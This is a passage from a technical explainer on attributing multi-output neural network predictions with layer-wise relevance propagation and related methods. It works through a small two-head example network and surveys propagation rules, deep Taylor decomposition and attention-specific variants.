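# Explaining multi-output neural networks with layer-wise relevance propagation and related attribution methods

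## Networks with several outputs and what an attribution is

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) is a method for explaining a trained neural network's output for one input. It takes a number at the network's output, such as an image classifier's score for "dog", and passes it back through the layers until every input feature (every pixel, say) has a share of it. According to Fraunhofer HHI's *Layer-wise Relevance Propagation*, a group at that Berlin institute introduced the method in 2015 with collaborators from TU Berlin and the University of Oslo. LRP is one of many attribution methods, all of which divide credit for an output among the input features.

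Attribution methods are usually introduced for a function with a single output. *Explaining Deep Neural Networks and Beyond* (Samek, Montavon and colleagues, 2020), for example, starts from a function that maps a list of features to one real number. But an image classifier produces a score for every class, and a language model produces one for every word in its vocabulary. Explaining such a network requires first choosing an output. It also requires dealing with the layers that all the outputs share, because those layers take part in every explanation.

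### A small network with two heads

A neural network is a stack of layers of simple units called neurons. A neuron multiplies each number it receives by a weight, adds up the products, usually adds a constant (the bias), and applies a nonlinear function to the sum. The result is the neuron's activation. Training sets the weights and biases, which then stay fixed. A common nonlinear function is the rectified linear unit, ReLU(z) = max(0, z), which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero.

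The following network is small enough to compute by hand. It has two inputs with no particular meaning, made-up weights, and no biases.

```
Inputs          x1 = 1,  x2 = 2

Shared trunk    h1 = ReLU(2·x1 + x2) = ReLU(4) = 4
                h2 = ReLU(−x1 + x2)  = ReLU(1) = 1

Head A          A = h1 + 2·h2 = 4 + 2 = 6
Head B          B = h1 − 2·h2 = 4 − 2 = 2
```

Computing the outputs from the inputs like this is called a forward pass. The units h1 and h2 feed both outputs, so they make up the shared trunk. A and B are the output heads. Each head here is a single neuron with no ReLU, but a head can have many layers. The term "shared trunk" comes from surveys of multi-task learning. *Multi-Task Learning with Deep Neural Networks* (Crawshaw, 2020) uses it for a feature extractor common to all tasks, followed by a separate output branch for each. Other papers call the same thing a backbone or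 an encoder.

Two heads that share a trunk can depend on the same hidden unit in opposite ways. Increasing h1 by one raises both A and B by one, but increasing h2 by one raises A by two and lowers B by two. Since h2 counts for A and against B, its importance can only be stated for a particular head.

(Not every network with several tasks has so clean a shape. Crawshaw also describes cascades, in which one task's output becomes part of the next task's input, and cross-stitch networks, in which each task has its own network and the parallel layers exchange mixtures of their activations. In a cascade, an explanation of the last output has to pass through the earlier ones.)

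### Scores, probabilities and competition

If the small network is a classifier, 6 and 2 are its logits, the raw scores before conversion to probabilities. Either of two functions can convert them, and the difference between the functions matters when there are several outputs.

Softmax takes all the logits together. For class k with logit z_k, the probability is

p_k = exp(z_k) / (exp(z_1) + exp(z_2) + …),

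where the sum in the denominator runs over every class. The probabilities therefore add up to 1. Sigmoid takes one logit at a time, p = 1 / (1 + exp(−z)), and ignores the rest. The table applies both to the small network, and then repeats the calculation after an extra bias of 4 in head B has lifted B from 2 to 6.

| Function on the heads | A | B | A after B rises to 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax | 0.982 | 0.018 | 0.500 |
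| Sigmoid | 0.998 | 0.881 | 0.998 |
| None (two measured quantities) | 6 | 2 | 6 |

Outputs compete under softmax, so A loses nearly half its probability although nothing in head A has changed. *ECSEL* (2026), a paper on interpretable classifiers, derives the general condition for a feature to raise a class's probability. Let G_k be the rate at which a proportional change in the feature moves the logit of class k. The probability of class k then moves at the rate p_k × (G_k − Σ p_r·G_r), with the sum over all classes r. Increasing the feature therefore raises the probability of class k only if G_k is greater than the probability-weighted average of the rates for all classes. A feature can raise a class's logit but lower its probability if it raises the logit of a strong rival faster.

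### Four kinds of output

Softmax suits questions with exactly one right answer, and the largest everyday example is the language model. *Multi-Token Prediction Done Right* (2026) describes the standard layout. A trunk turns the text so far into a vector, and a linear output head turns that vector into one logit for every token (a word or piece of a word) in the vocabulary. A softmax then turns the logits into a probability distribution over the next token, so raising one token's logit lowers the probability of every other token.

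A photo-tagging network is different because "dog", "beach" and "sunset" may all be true of one picture. Such a multi-label network normally has one sigmoid per label. The outputs can still move together or in opposite directions because they share a trunk. In the small network, for example, h2 pushes A and B in opposite directions without any softmax. This opposition comes from the trained weights, since each sigmoid depends only on its own label's score.

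In a multi-task network, the heads predict different quantities. Crawshaw's example is TCDCN, a 2014 network for face photographs that learns to locate facial landmarks, estimate head pose and infer facial attributes from one stack of shared layers. The heads' outputs often have different units of measurement. *Multi-Task Learning for Dense Prediction Tasks* (Vandenhende, Georgoulis and colleagues, 2020) mentions a car that has to segment lane markings, detect objects and estimate their distance. A distance in metres does not compete with a lane-marking score, and their sum is meaningless.

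The last kind produces an output for each pixel or each detected object, so the number of outputs can become very large. *Mask R-CNN* (He, Gkioxari and colleagues, 2017) introduced an object detector that gives every detected object a class, a bounding box and a mask marking the pixels that belong to it. The detector computes one mask per class, so with 80 classes and masks of 28 by 28 cells, it produces 62,720 mask values for a single object. The designer decides whether such values compete. Networks that label pixels usually applied a softmax at each pixel, which makes the classes compete. He and colleagues instead used a sigmoid at each pixel and left the choice of class to a separate branch, and they found this separation essential for telling individual objects apart.

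In many networks, some outputs compete with each other and others do not. *Better & Faster Large Language Models via Multi-token Prediction* (2024) describes a language model with one trunk and several heads, each predicting a different future token. Tokens compete within a head but not across heads. In *Per-Pixel Classification is Not All You Need for Semantic Segmentation* (2021), each segment of an image gets a softmax over class labels plus a "no object" label, while the masks come from sigmoids and may overlap. Competition is therefore a property of a pair of outputs rather than of the whole network.

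### An attribution map belongs to one number

Attribution is easy for a linear model. *Interpreting Deep Neural Networks with the Package innsight* (Koenen and Wright, 2023) gives the prediction as β0 + x1·β1 + x2·β2 + …, where each product x_i·β_i is the contribution of feature i for a particular input, while the coefficient β_i alone describes the model in general. A deep network has no such products to read off, and attribution methods are different proposals for what to use instead.

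Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017), in *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks*, define attribution for a network with several outputs. The network takes an input x with N features and produces outputs S_1(x), S_2(x) and so on, one per output neuron. Given a target neuron c, an attribution method returns N numbers, one for each feature's contribution to S_c(x). These numbers, arranged in the shape of the input, form the attribution map. For an image, the map is usually shown as a heatmap, with one colour for features that raise the output and another for features that lower it.

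A map thus depends on the input, the network and the chosen number. Many methods also need a baseline, a reference input that stands for the absence of the features, such as an all-black image. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (2017), for example, defines attribution relative to a baseline. The map describes how the network computed the number and is only indirectly about the world, so a pixel that gets a large share of a tumour score may have nothing to do with tumours.

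A network with K outputs therefore has K maps for the same input. Fraunhofer HHI notes that LRP can produce a heatmap for any possible prediction, including ones the network did not make, so there is a map for B = 2 as well as for A = 6. One can also combine outputs into a single number, such as A − B = 4 or A + B = 8, and each combination has its own map. The question "Why did the network produce this output?" is so far incomplete until someone specifies which number to explain. Koenen and Wright treat this choice as a separate step between the forward pass and the backward pass. Their software has one setting for which output to explain and another for whether to ignore the last activation function. The second is on by default, so a user who never checks it gets an explanation of a logit and may believe it explains a probability.

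The difference between logits and probabilities can affect attributions. Adding the same amount to every logit leaves the softmax probabilities unchanged, even if that amount depends on the input. For example, logits of 16 and 12 give probabilities of 0.982 and 0.018, as do logits of 6 and 2. In *A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores*, Lerma and Lucas (2023) used this to alter VGG19, a well-known image classifier. They increased every logit by ten times the summed activation at the top-left position of the last pooling layer. The altered network gives the same probabilities as the original for every image. But when they computed heatmaps from logits with Grad-CAM, a gradient-based method, the heatmaps moved to the top-left corner, whether the target was a soccer ball, a maze or a dog. Heatmaps computed from probabilities did not change. Further training would not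 remove the added term, because the training loss depends only on the probabilities.

This demonstration uses a few images, one method and a deliberately altered network. Lerma and Lucas expect much of the argument to extend to LRP and think ordinary training could conceivably produce similar terms, but they tested neither possibility. In a companion paper, *Pre or Post-Softmax Scores in Gradient-based Attribution Methods, What is Best?* (2023), they conclude that the network's designers intend the probability to be its output and that the logit is only an intermediate value.

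Probabilities also have a drawback, because they flatten out as they approach 1. If A's logit rises from 6 to 8 while B's stays at 2, A's softmax probability rises only from 0.982 to 0.998, which hides much of the new evidence for A. Logits keep that evidence visible, and they fit the reading in Samek and colleagues, where a class score is the amount of evidence for or against that class. However, *Layer-wise Target Propagation* (2026), which presents a relevance method that explains logits, acknowledges that explaining only the logits misses some suppressive mechanisms in language models.

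Experiment has not settled the matter. *A Backdoor-based Explainable AI Benchmark for High Fidelity Evaluation of Attributions* (2024) compared the two choices and found that methods based on class activation maps, the group to which Grad-CAM belongs, did better with probabilities. Methods that integrate gradients along a path did better with logits, and plain gradient methods fluctuated between the two. It probably makes more sense to treat the logit and the softmax probability as two different questions. The logit is about the evidence for one class, and the probability is about that class measured against all its rivals. (With a sigmoid the gap is narrower, since each probability fixes its logit and no hidden common term can slip in.)

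A reader of a heatmap can reasonably expect to know which number it explains. In *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, Sarpong and Commey (2026) propose a checklist for attribution studies whose first item includes stating the scalar output, whether it is a class logit, a probability, a regression output or a loss. When two methods disagree about the same input, they advise first checking that both explained the same output over the same features. If they did not, the disagreement is weak evidence about either method.

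### Three families of methods

Once the number to be explained is fixed, there are three main ways to get a map from it. Perturbation methods remove or alter part of the input, run the network again and record how much the chosen output changes. *Bridging Human and Model Attention* (2026) writes this change as the difference between two values of a single class logit. Gradient methods compute how fast the chosen output would change if each feature changed very slightly. Relevance methods, such as LRP, redistribute the output value itself, and *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression* (2026) describes the redistribution as proportional to what each neuron contributed on the forward pass. The divisions between these groups are a matter of convention, and *Playing the network backward* (2026) uses much the same grouping but puts class activation maps in a separate group.

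The families also differ in how much computation they need. Ancona and colleagues note that perturbation can take hours for a single image because the number of forward passes grows with the number of features, whereas the gradient and relevance methods need about one forward and one backward pass for each chosen output. In the version of LRP that Ancona and colleagues describe, the backward pass starts with the chosen output neuron at its own value and all other output neurons at zero. To explain head A of the small network, it starts with 6 on A and 0 on B.

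## How layer-wise relevance propagation explains one output

Bach and colleagues (2015), in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, call the quantity that LRP passes backward relevance. The procedure has five steps:

1. Run the network on the input and keep every activation.
2. Put the chosen output's value on its own neuron as the starting relevance, and put zero on every other output neuron.
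3. Divide each neuron's relevance among the neurons that feed it, in proportion to what each of them contributed to its value.
4. At each lower neuron, add up all the shares that arrive from above. The sum is that neuron's relevance.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4, one layer at a time, down to the input.

In *Explaining the Decisions of Convolutional and Recurrent Neural Networks*, Samek, Arras and colleagues start from the logit rather than the softmax probability. Most variants of LRP change only step 3. The simplest, LRP-0, defines a neuron's contribution as its activation times the connecting weight. The calculation for head A of the small network is as follows.

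```
Start           R(A) = 6

A to hidden     contributions 4 and 2, total 6
                R(h1) = 4/6 · 6 = 4
                R(h2) = 2/6 · 6 = 2

h1 to inputs    contributions 2 and 2, total 4
                x1 gets 2/4 · 4 = 2       x2 gets 2/4 · 4 = 2

h2 to inputs    contributions −1 and 2, total 1
                x1 gets −1/1 · 2 = −2     x2 gets 2/1 · 2 = 4

Sum             R(x1) = 2 − 2 = 0         R(x2) = 2 + 4 = 6
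```

The input shares add up to 6, the value of A, because each neuron passed on exactly what it received. This property is called conservation. *Explaining and Interpreting LSTMs* (Arras, Arjona-Medina et al., 2019) compares it to Kirchhoff's law for electric circuits, under which the current leaving a junction equals the current entering it.

The network uses x1, but x1 gets a score of zero because it adds 2 to A through h1 and subtracts 2 through h2. While both hidden units are active, A = (2·x1 + x2) + 2·(−x1 + x2) = 3·x2, so a small change in x1 does not change A.

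### Negative evidence

Some inputs contribute negatively to a neuron, as x1 does at h2, and the propagation rules differ mainly in how they treat these negative contributions. In the table below, a_j is the activation of lower neuron j, w_jk is the weight from j to upper neuron k, and z_jk = a_j·w_jk is the contribution of j to k. A superscript plus sets negative values to zero, and a superscript minus sets positive values to zero. Sums run over all neurons i that feed into k.

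| Rule | Fraction of k's relevance that goes to j | Negative contributions |
|---|---|---|
| LRP-0 | z_jk / Σ z_ik | Get negative relevance at full weight |
| LRP-ε | z_jk / (Σ z_ik ± ε) | Keep their sign, but all shares shrink, most of all where contributions nearly cancel |
| LRP-γ | a_j·(w_jk + γ·w_jk⁺) / Σ a_i·(w_ik + γ·w_ik⁺) | Count for less as γ grows |
| αβ-rule | α·z_jk⁺ / Σ z_ik⁺ − β·z_jk⁻ / Σ z_ik⁻ | Get a separate total, whose size β sets |
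| z⁺-rule | z_jk⁺ / Σ z_ik⁺ | Get nothing |
| Bounded-pixel rule (first layer) | (x_j·w_jk − low_j·w_jk⁺ − high_j·w_jk⁻) / sum of the same over all pixels | Get zero or positive relevance |

(The stabiliser ε takes the sign of the sum beside it, so that it always pushes the denominator away from zero. And if neuron k has negative relevance, every sign in the last column flips.)

The αβ-rule has two sign conventions. Samek and colleagues subtract the β term, as in the table, and require α − β = 1. *Towards Best Practice in Explaining Neural Network Decisions with LRP* (Kohlbrenner, Bauer and colleagues, 2019) requires α + β = 1, so β is negative whenever α is greater than 1. The same common setting is therefore written as α = 2, β = 1 in the first convention and α = 2, β = −1 in the second. With α = 1 and β = 0, both conventions give the z⁺-rule, which LRP-γ also approaches as γ goes to infinity.

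Applied to head A, the rules give quite different maps.

| Rule | x1 | x2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| LRP-0 | 0 | 6 | 6 |
| LRP-ε with ε = 1 | 0.51 | 3.09 | 3.60 |
| LRP-γ with γ = 1 | 1.33 | 4.67 | 6 |
| z⁺-rule | 2 | 4 | 6 |
| LRP-0, then the bounded-pixel rule with limits 0 and 2 | 2.67 | 3.33 | 6 |
| αβ-rule with α = 2, β = 1, as usually implemented | 4 | 16 | 20 |

LRP-0 and the z⁺-rule assign the same relevance to the hidden units, 4 to h1 and 2 to h2, and redistribute h1's relevance to the inputs in the same way. They differ at h2, where the z⁺-rule drops x1's contribution of −1 and sends all of h2's relevance to x2. As a result, x1 does not receive the −2 that cancels its support through h1 under LRP-0, and x2 receives 2 through h2 instead of 4. The z⁺-rule therefore gives (2, 4), while LRP-0 gives (0, 6). The LRP-0 map better describes how A responds to small changes. The z⁺ map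 shows which inputs supported the active hidden units, regardless of those inputs' other effects.

The bounded-pixel rule gives x1 positive relevance at h2, a unit that x1 suppresses, because x1 could have been as high as 2 but was only 1, so it reduced h2 by less than it could have. Samek and colleagues recommend a special rule for the first layer because LRP-γ and the αβ-rule assume positive inputs, and preprocessed pixels, unlike ReLU activations, may be negative. For inputs without limits, they list a rule that divides relevance in proportion to squared weights. Another rule, the flat rule, divides relevance evenly to blur the map deliberately.

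The z⁺-rule's clear advantage over LRP-0 is stability. If x2 is 1.01 instead of 2, h2 is only 0.01 and its relevance is only 0.02. Because LRP-0 divides by 0.01, it still sends −2 to x1 and 2.02 to x2, and the map for A is (0, 3.03). If x2 then falls to 0.99, h2 switches off and the map becomes (2, 0.99), although A has only fallen from 3.03 to 2.99. Under the z⁺-rule, the same change in x2 moves the map from (2, 1.03) to (2, 0.99).

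In *Relevance Propagation as Entropic Optimal Transport on Filippov Neural Networks*, Gibaru and Nyiri (2026) prove that LRP-0 can jump at the point where a ReLU switches on, while the z⁺-rule stays continuous there. On the image classifier VGG16, a perturbation with a standard deviation of 0.00001 changed the LRP-0 map by 1.5 percent and the maps from their other rules by about 0.1 percent or less.

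### Deep Taylor decomposition

The propagation rules began as heuristics. Montavon and colleagues offered a derivation in 2017, called deep Taylor decomposition. A first-order Taylor expansion approximates a function around a reference point by a linear function, which splits into one term per feature. If the original function is zero at the reference point (a root point), the terms account for the whole output.

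Samek and colleagues explain that a single Taylor expansion of a whole deep network works badly because good root points are hard to find among so many dimensions and the gradients are noisy. Deep Taylor decomposition instead makes a small expansion at every neuron. It assumes that near the given input, a neuron's relevance is its activation times a constant, R_k = a_k·c_k. The expansion then gives lower neuron j the share (a_j − ã_j)·w_jk·c_k, where ã_j is j's value at the root point. There are no higher-order terms because an active ReLU is linear.

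In the small network, h2 has an activation of 1 and a relevance of 2, so its constant is 2. The root point x1 = 0, x2 = 0 gives shares of (1 − 0)·(−1)·2 = −2 and (2 − 0)·1·2 = 4, which is the LRP-0 result. The root point x1 = 1, x2 = 1 gives 0 and 2, which is the z⁺-rule result. The input relevances are therefore (0, 6) under LRP-0 and (2, 4) under the z⁺-rule because the two rules use different points at which h2 is zero. LRP-0 compares the input with one in which both features are absent, while the z⁺-rule keeps x1 fixed and lowers x2 until h2 reaches zero.

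Gu, Yang and Tresp (2018), in *Understanding Individual Decisions of CNNs via Contrastive Backpropagation*, object to the starting assumption. They take it to mean that a neuron's relevance equals its activation, and they point out that this is true only in the last layer. In the small network, for example, h2 has an activation of 1 but a relevance of 2. They also prove that, under this assumption, including all the higher-order terms leads to the same rules. Truncating the expansion therefore cannot be the reason they found similar maps for different classes.

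The later chapter by Samek and colleagues requires only that a neuron's relevance be proportional to its activation, with a constant of 1 at the output and other values in lower layers. The objection does not rule out this weaker assumption. It holds exactly in the small network, where h2's relevance is 2·h2 whenever h2 is active, but only approximately in a deep network. The chapter argues that under LRP-γ, the supposed constant depends on the activations only through two nested sums, which dilute the effect of any one activation. This argument is plausible, but it does not bound the error.

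A more damaging criticism concerns the choice of root points. *A Rigorous Study of the Deep Taylor Decomposition* (Sixt and Landgraf, 2022) shows that if the root points stay fixed while the input varies slightly, the method reduces to multiplying the gradient by the input. If the root points may move with the input, as the one for the z⁺-rule does, they can be chosen to justify any explanation. Deep Taylor decomposition is therefore more useful for seeing what comparison a rule makes than for proving that the rule is right.

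### Different rules at different depths

Early applications of LRP used one rule for the whole network. By 2019, practitioners had mostly switched to composites of several rules, with LRP-ε or LRP-0 in the fully connected layers near the output, the αβ-rule in the convolutional layers below them, and the flat or bounded-pixel rule at the input.

Using LRP-0 in every layer of a deep network gives a speckled map, because LRP-0 closely follows the gradient (in a ReLU network without biases it equals gradient times input), and the gradient changes erratically between neighbouring inputs. Using the αβ-rule in every layer gives a smooth map, but it tends to mark every object in the picture, whichever class is being explained. A composite keeps both positive and negative contributions in the top layers, where classes separate, and favours positive contributions in the lower layers, where the effect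 of a single pixel is hard to determine anyway.

Kohlbrenner and colleagues were the first to measure the difference. They used two trained image classifiers and two datasets with boxes drawn around the objects. One dataset was about 10,000 images from Pascal VOC, many showing several classes, and the other was the 50,000 validation images of ImageNet. For each map, they computed the fraction of positive relevance inside the box of the class being explained, then multiplied it by the ratio of image area to box area. A map that spreads relevance evenly scores 1.

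| Rule | Pascal VOC (CaffeNet) | ImageNet (VGG16) |
|---|---|---|
| Composite, α = 2, flat rule at the input | 2.72 | 1.90 |
| Composite, α = 1 | 2.66 | 1.70 |
| LRP-0 everywhere | 2.13 | 1.35 |
| αβ-rule everywhere, α = 2 | 1.84 | 1.70 |
| αβ-rule everywhere, α = 1 | 1.49 | 1.61 |

The composites score clearly higher on Pascal VOC, where a map has to pick out one class among several. Their advantage is less consistent on ImageNet, where the composite with α = 1 only ties with the uniform αβ-rule at α = 2. The score also depends on the assumption that the networks use the object rather than its surroundings. Kohlbrenner and colleagues tested this by covering one or the other, and covering the object lowered the class score more sharply. Still, an accurate map would score lower if the network used some background.

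The LRP rules that work best depend on the network. Samek and colleagues report that LRP-ε works well on a convolutional network for text, and that using the z⁺-rule throughout worked better than a composite of rules on a network that answers questions about images. For an unfamiliar ReLU network, they suggest trying the z⁺-rule in every hidden layer first, partly because it has no parameters to tune.

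### Where conservation breaks

Two rules break conservation by themselves. LRP-ε does so by design. In the earlier table, its shares add up to 3.60 instead of 6, and the loss falls most heavily where the evidence conflicts: h2, whose inputs pull in opposite directions, loses half its relevance and h1 loses a fifth. (An ε of 1 is far larger than anyone would use in practice.)

The αβ-rule breaks conservation by accident. Gibaru and Nyiri show that it conserves relevance only if every neuron has both positive and negative contributions, a condition they say the literature leaves implicit. Head A has no negative contributions, so its β term is undefined. Implementations drop the term, and with α = 2 the neuron passes on 12 after receiving 6. Relevance also doubles at h1, which brings the total to 20. Gibaru and Nyiri fix this by using the ordinary z⁺ shares at any neuron whose contributions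 are all positive. The αβ-rule then gives (0, 6) for head A.

Biases are the most common reason that some relevance never reaches the inputs. Suppose that head A had a bias of 4, so that A = 10. Arras and colleagues treat a bias as an extra neuron whose activation is always 1. This neuron would keep 4 of the 10 units because nothing feeds into it, and the inputs would share the remaining 6, which leaves part of the output unexplained. Gu and colleagues leave biases out of the backward pass, so the inputs would share all 10 units. This credits the inputs with 4 units that the network would have added for any input.

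Normalisation layers rescale activations. Batch normalisation, the usual kind in image networks, applies a fixed scale and shift after training. Samek and colleagues therefore merge it into the neighbouring layer before running LRP, and the shift becomes part of that layer's bias. Layer normalisation, the usual kind in language models, cannot be merged because its scale depends on the current input.

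Skip connections add a block's input to its output, so relevance propagates back along two paths. Where the skip path is a plain copy, the original LRP still applies. *Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation with Conservation Property for ResNet*, by Otsuki, Iida and colleagues, addresses the harder case in which the skip path also changes the size of the layer. Its method splits the relevance where the paths meet, in proportion to the absolute value of each path's contribution. If the skip path contributes 5 and the block contributes −3, a relevance of 2 splits into 1.25 and 0.75. LRP-0 would give 5 and −3. Both splits conserve the total, but using absolute values hides that the block reduced the result.

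Otsuki and colleagues tested their version of LRP on ResNet-50 by inserting and deleting pixels in order of relevance and tracking the class probability. Their combined score on ImageNet was 54.5, against 37.1 for Grad-CAM and 1.1 for ordinary LRP. However, much of the gain came from rounding the finished map to a few levels. In a separate comparison with a simpler way of treating the skip connections, the score was 51.0 with rounding and 37.6 without it, barely above Grad-CAM. Rounding also changes the relevance values, so the displayed map no longer adds up to the output.

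### Attention

The transformer networks behind current language models are built around attention layers. For each token, an attention layer computes a score for every token it has access to, turns the scores into weights with a softmax, and adds up the tokens' value vectors, each multiplied by its weight. The weights and the value vectors both depend on the input, and none of the rules so far cover how to divide relevance between two such factors.

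The same problem had come up with LSTMs, an older kind of network for sequences, in which a gate between 0 and 1 multiplies a signal. Arras and colleagues give all the relevance to the signal and none to the gate, reasoning that the gate controls the flow of information but isn't information itself. Deep Taylor decomposition supports this choice, because the nearest root point sets the signal to zero and leaves the gate unchanged. Other researchers divided the relevance equally or in proportion to the two activations, but Samek and colleagues report that giving it all to the signal worked clearly better on standard LSTMs. In *XAI for Transformers*, Ali and colleagues (2022) applied the idea to attention by treating the attention weights as constants.

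The drawback is that such a map says which values the layer passed on but not why it attended to them. *AttnLRP* (Achtibat, Hatefi and colleagues, 2024) therefore sends relevance into the attention weights as well. Its main additions are these:

```
Product a·v with relevance R     a gets R/2, v gets R/2

Softmax from scores s to         R(s_i) = s_i · ( R(p_i) − p_i · Σ R(p_j) )
weights p

Layer normalisation              relevance passes through unchanged
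```

When a neuron adds up many such products, LRP-ε first gives each product its share of the relevance, and the product's two factors then split that share equally. The softmax rule comes from a Taylor expansion. It accounts for how raising one score lowers all the other weights, but it does not conserve relevance. With scores of 1 and 0, the weights are 0.73 and 0.27. If the first weight has a relevance of 2 and the second has none, the first score gets 1·(2 − 0.73·2) = 0.54 and the second gets 0. The constant term of the expansion absorbs the remaining relevance, much as a bias does.

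Achtibat and colleagues found that their maps were more faithful than those of earlier methods on vision transformers and on language models including LLaMA 2 and Mixtral, and that producing them took about as much computation as one backward pass. Their rule of splitting relevance equally between the factors of a product conserves relevance, but so does the rule that assigns it all to the signal, so only tests of faithfulness can show which is better.

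### Reformulations from 2025 and 2026

Nyiri and Gibaru (2025), in *Relative Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, try to eliminate division by small numbers. Their rule multiplies each contribution by the relevance of the neuron above and divides by that neuron's number of inputs instead of the sum of the contributions. The rule has no settings to tune, and they state that it satisfies conservation up to a constant factor.

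For head A, the rule gives 12 and 6 in the hidden layer and (9, 18) at the inputs, a total of 27. The factor varies between neurons. h1 receives 12 and passes on 24, while h2 receives 6 and passes on 3, so strongly active units gain influence at the expense of weakly active ones. This changes the map's proportions as well as its scale. x1 gets a third of the total, whereas LRP-0 gives it zero.

Nyiri and Gibaru tested the rule on handwritten digits with a grey, uneven background. They kept the pixels with the most relevance, blackened the rest and had the network classify what remained. With the top 5 percent by absolute relevance, accuracy exceeded 98 percent for every digit. But the older rules also soon passed 95 percent in this kind of test, so the new rule's simplicity and cleaner-looking maps are stronger reasons to prefer it than these accuracy results.

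Xiong, Schnake and colleagues (2026), in *Normalized Relevance Measure as a Unifying Framework*, keep the existing rules and give a clearer account of what they compute. Their basic unit is a walk, a path that visits one neuron in each layer. They scale the relevance of all walks to add up to 1 and then treat it much like a probability that can be negative. Under LRP-0, head A has four walks:

| Walk | Relevance |
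|---|---|
| x1, h1, A | 1/3 |
| x2, h1, A | 1/3 |
| x1, h2, A | −1/3 |
| x2, h2, A | 2/3 |

The walks that start at x1 sum to 0, which is x1's share in the ordinary map. The separate walks show the cancellation, which is not visible in the sum. Xiong and colleagues prove that ordinary LRP and variants that follow relevance through a chosen hidden neuron compute sums over particular sets of walks.

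They then checked whether the relevance passing jointly through neurons in two layers matches the joint effect of removing those neurons. On a small digit classifier the correlation was 0.95, against 0.46 for adding up ordinary LRP scores. It fell to 0.45 for three layers and was 0.53 for channels in VGG16, with ordinary LRP near zero in both cases. The comparison is somewhat lopsided because they had no established method to compare against and had to improvise baselines. The drop from two layers to three is probably more informative than the lead over those baselines.

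Gibaru and Nyiri recast LRP as an optimisation problem. They start with reference proportions in which each neuron should divide its relevance. They then look for the relevance-conserving flow closest to these proportions, as measured by relative entropy, which is zero when the proportions match. They prove that exactly one flow reaches zero. This flow is LRP-0 if the reference uses signed contributions, the z⁺-rule if it uses positive contributions, and the αβ-rule if it uses a weighted mixture.

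The theorem puts the known rules into one formula and makes conservation a condition of the problem. Choosing a rule now means choosing a reference, and Gibaru and Nyiri acknowledge that the theorem neither singles out a reference nor guarantees a faithful map.

The formula suggests new rules. Under one, a neuron with a high activation relative to its layer sends more of its relevance to its positive contributions, and a weakly active neuron sends more to its negative ones. On ConvNeXt-Tiny, an image classifier whose hidden values can be negative, this rule had the highest faithfulness score of those tested, while the z⁺-rule did not conserve all of the output. For head A, the new rule assigns 3.5 to x1 and 2.5 to x2. Because h2 is weakly active, three quarters of its relevance goes to x1 as positive relevance, even though x1 suppresses h2. The scores conserve the total of 6, but they rank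 x1 above x2 at a point where A depends only on x2.

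## Relevance in shared layers and the choice of starting values

All the maps so far explain head A. To explain head B, the backward pass starts with 2 on B and 0 on A, and LRP-0 runs as follows:

```
Start           R(B) = 2

B to hidden     contributions 4 and −2, total 2
                R(h1) = 4/2 · 2 = 4
                R(h2) = −2/2 · 2 = −2

h1 to inputs    x1 gets 2/4 · 4 = 2         x2 gets 2/4 · 4 = 2

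h2 to inputs    x1 gets −1/1 · (−2) = 2     x2 gets 2/1 · (−2) = −4

Sum             R(x1) = 2 + 2 = 4           R(x2) = 2 − 4 = −2
```

The map for B is (4, −2), whereas the map for A is (0, 6). Input x1 supports B by raising h1, which counts for B, and by lowering h2, which counts against B. Input x2 raises both units, but its effect through h2 is larger.

Only the first step of the backward pass depends on the head. Head A sends 4 to h1 and 2 to h2, while head B sends 4 and −2. In the trunk, h1 then passes half of its relevance to each input, and h2 multiplies its relevance by −1 for x1 and by 2 for x2, regardless of the head. *Model Guidance via Explanations Turns Image Classifiers into Segmentation Models* (2024) builds a decoder from this backward pass, with one branch per class. The branches differ only in their first layer, which holds that class's output weights.

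Stopping the backward pass in the trunk also shows which shared units contribute to which head. Here h1 supports both heads, and h2 supports A and opposes B. *Visual pathways from the perspective of cost functions* (2017) presented a similar visualization of AlexNet, an image classifier, after splitting its output layer into two softmax heads for different classification tasks. It coloured each shared feature by its contribution to either task, and most features in the fully connected layers contributed little.

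### One column per output

A propagation rule multiplies the relevance that a neuron receives by certain fractions. The fractions depend on the weights and activations but not on the relevance itself. Doubling the starting relevance therefore doubles the map, and adding two starting vectors adds their maps. For a fixed input x and fixed rules, the whole backward pass is a matrix multiplication:

map = M(x) · s

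Here s is the starting relevance, with one entry per output. M(x) has one row per input feature and one column per output, and column k is the map that results from placing 1 on output k and 0 on all the others. For the small network, the matrices are:

```
              LRP-0                z⁺-rule
              A      B             A      B
x1            0      2             1/3    1/2
x2            1     −1             2/3    1/2
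```

Multiplying the LRP-0 matrix by (6, 0) gives the map for A, and multiplying it by (0, 2) gives the map for B. Each column adds up to 1 because both rules conserve relevance in this network. The activations change with the input, so each input needs its own matrix. In practice nobody writes the matrix out, since a backward pass computes M(x)·s directly.

Bassi, Decherchi and Cavalli (2024) derive the same structure for LRP-ε in ReLU networks in *Faster ISNet for Background Bias Mitigation on Deep Neural Networks*. They show that the rule amounts to an ordinary gradient calculation, except that each active ReLU multiplies the gradient by a/(a + ε), where a is its activation, instead of passing it on unchanged. Multiplying the result by the input gives the relevance map. The documentation of Zennit, a PyTorch library for LRP and related methods, similarly describes the library's output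 as the product of the output attribution and a possibly modified Jacobian (the matrix of derivatives of every output with respect to every input).

The αβ-rule, the z⁺-rule and the rules for attention layers are all linear in this sense. Clipping, which sets negative relevance to zero, breaks the linearity. If an implementation clips relevance in the hidden layer, the LRP-0 map for A is still (0, 6), but the map for B becomes (2, 2), and the two add up to (2, 8). If relevance is instead propagated from both heads together, the relevance at h2 is 2 − 2 = 0, so nothing is clipped and the map is (4, 4). Taking absolute values, rounding a finished map and dividing it by its largest entry also break the linearity.

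The other exception is a rule that depends on the relevance a neuron receives. For example, if neurons with positive relevance used LRP-0 and neurons with negative relevance used the z⁺-rule, the separate maps would add up to (2, 6), while a joint start would again give (4, 4).

The entries of s can be anything, including nonlinear functions of the outputs. *AudioMNIST* (2018) lets the user choose the initial relevance. Much of the literature on explaining several outputs is about how to choose these values. According to *Empowering CAM-Based Methods with Capability to Generate Fine-Grained and High-Faithfulness Explanations* (2023), two well-known contrastive versions of LRP differ from the original only in their starting values.

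### Starting every head at once

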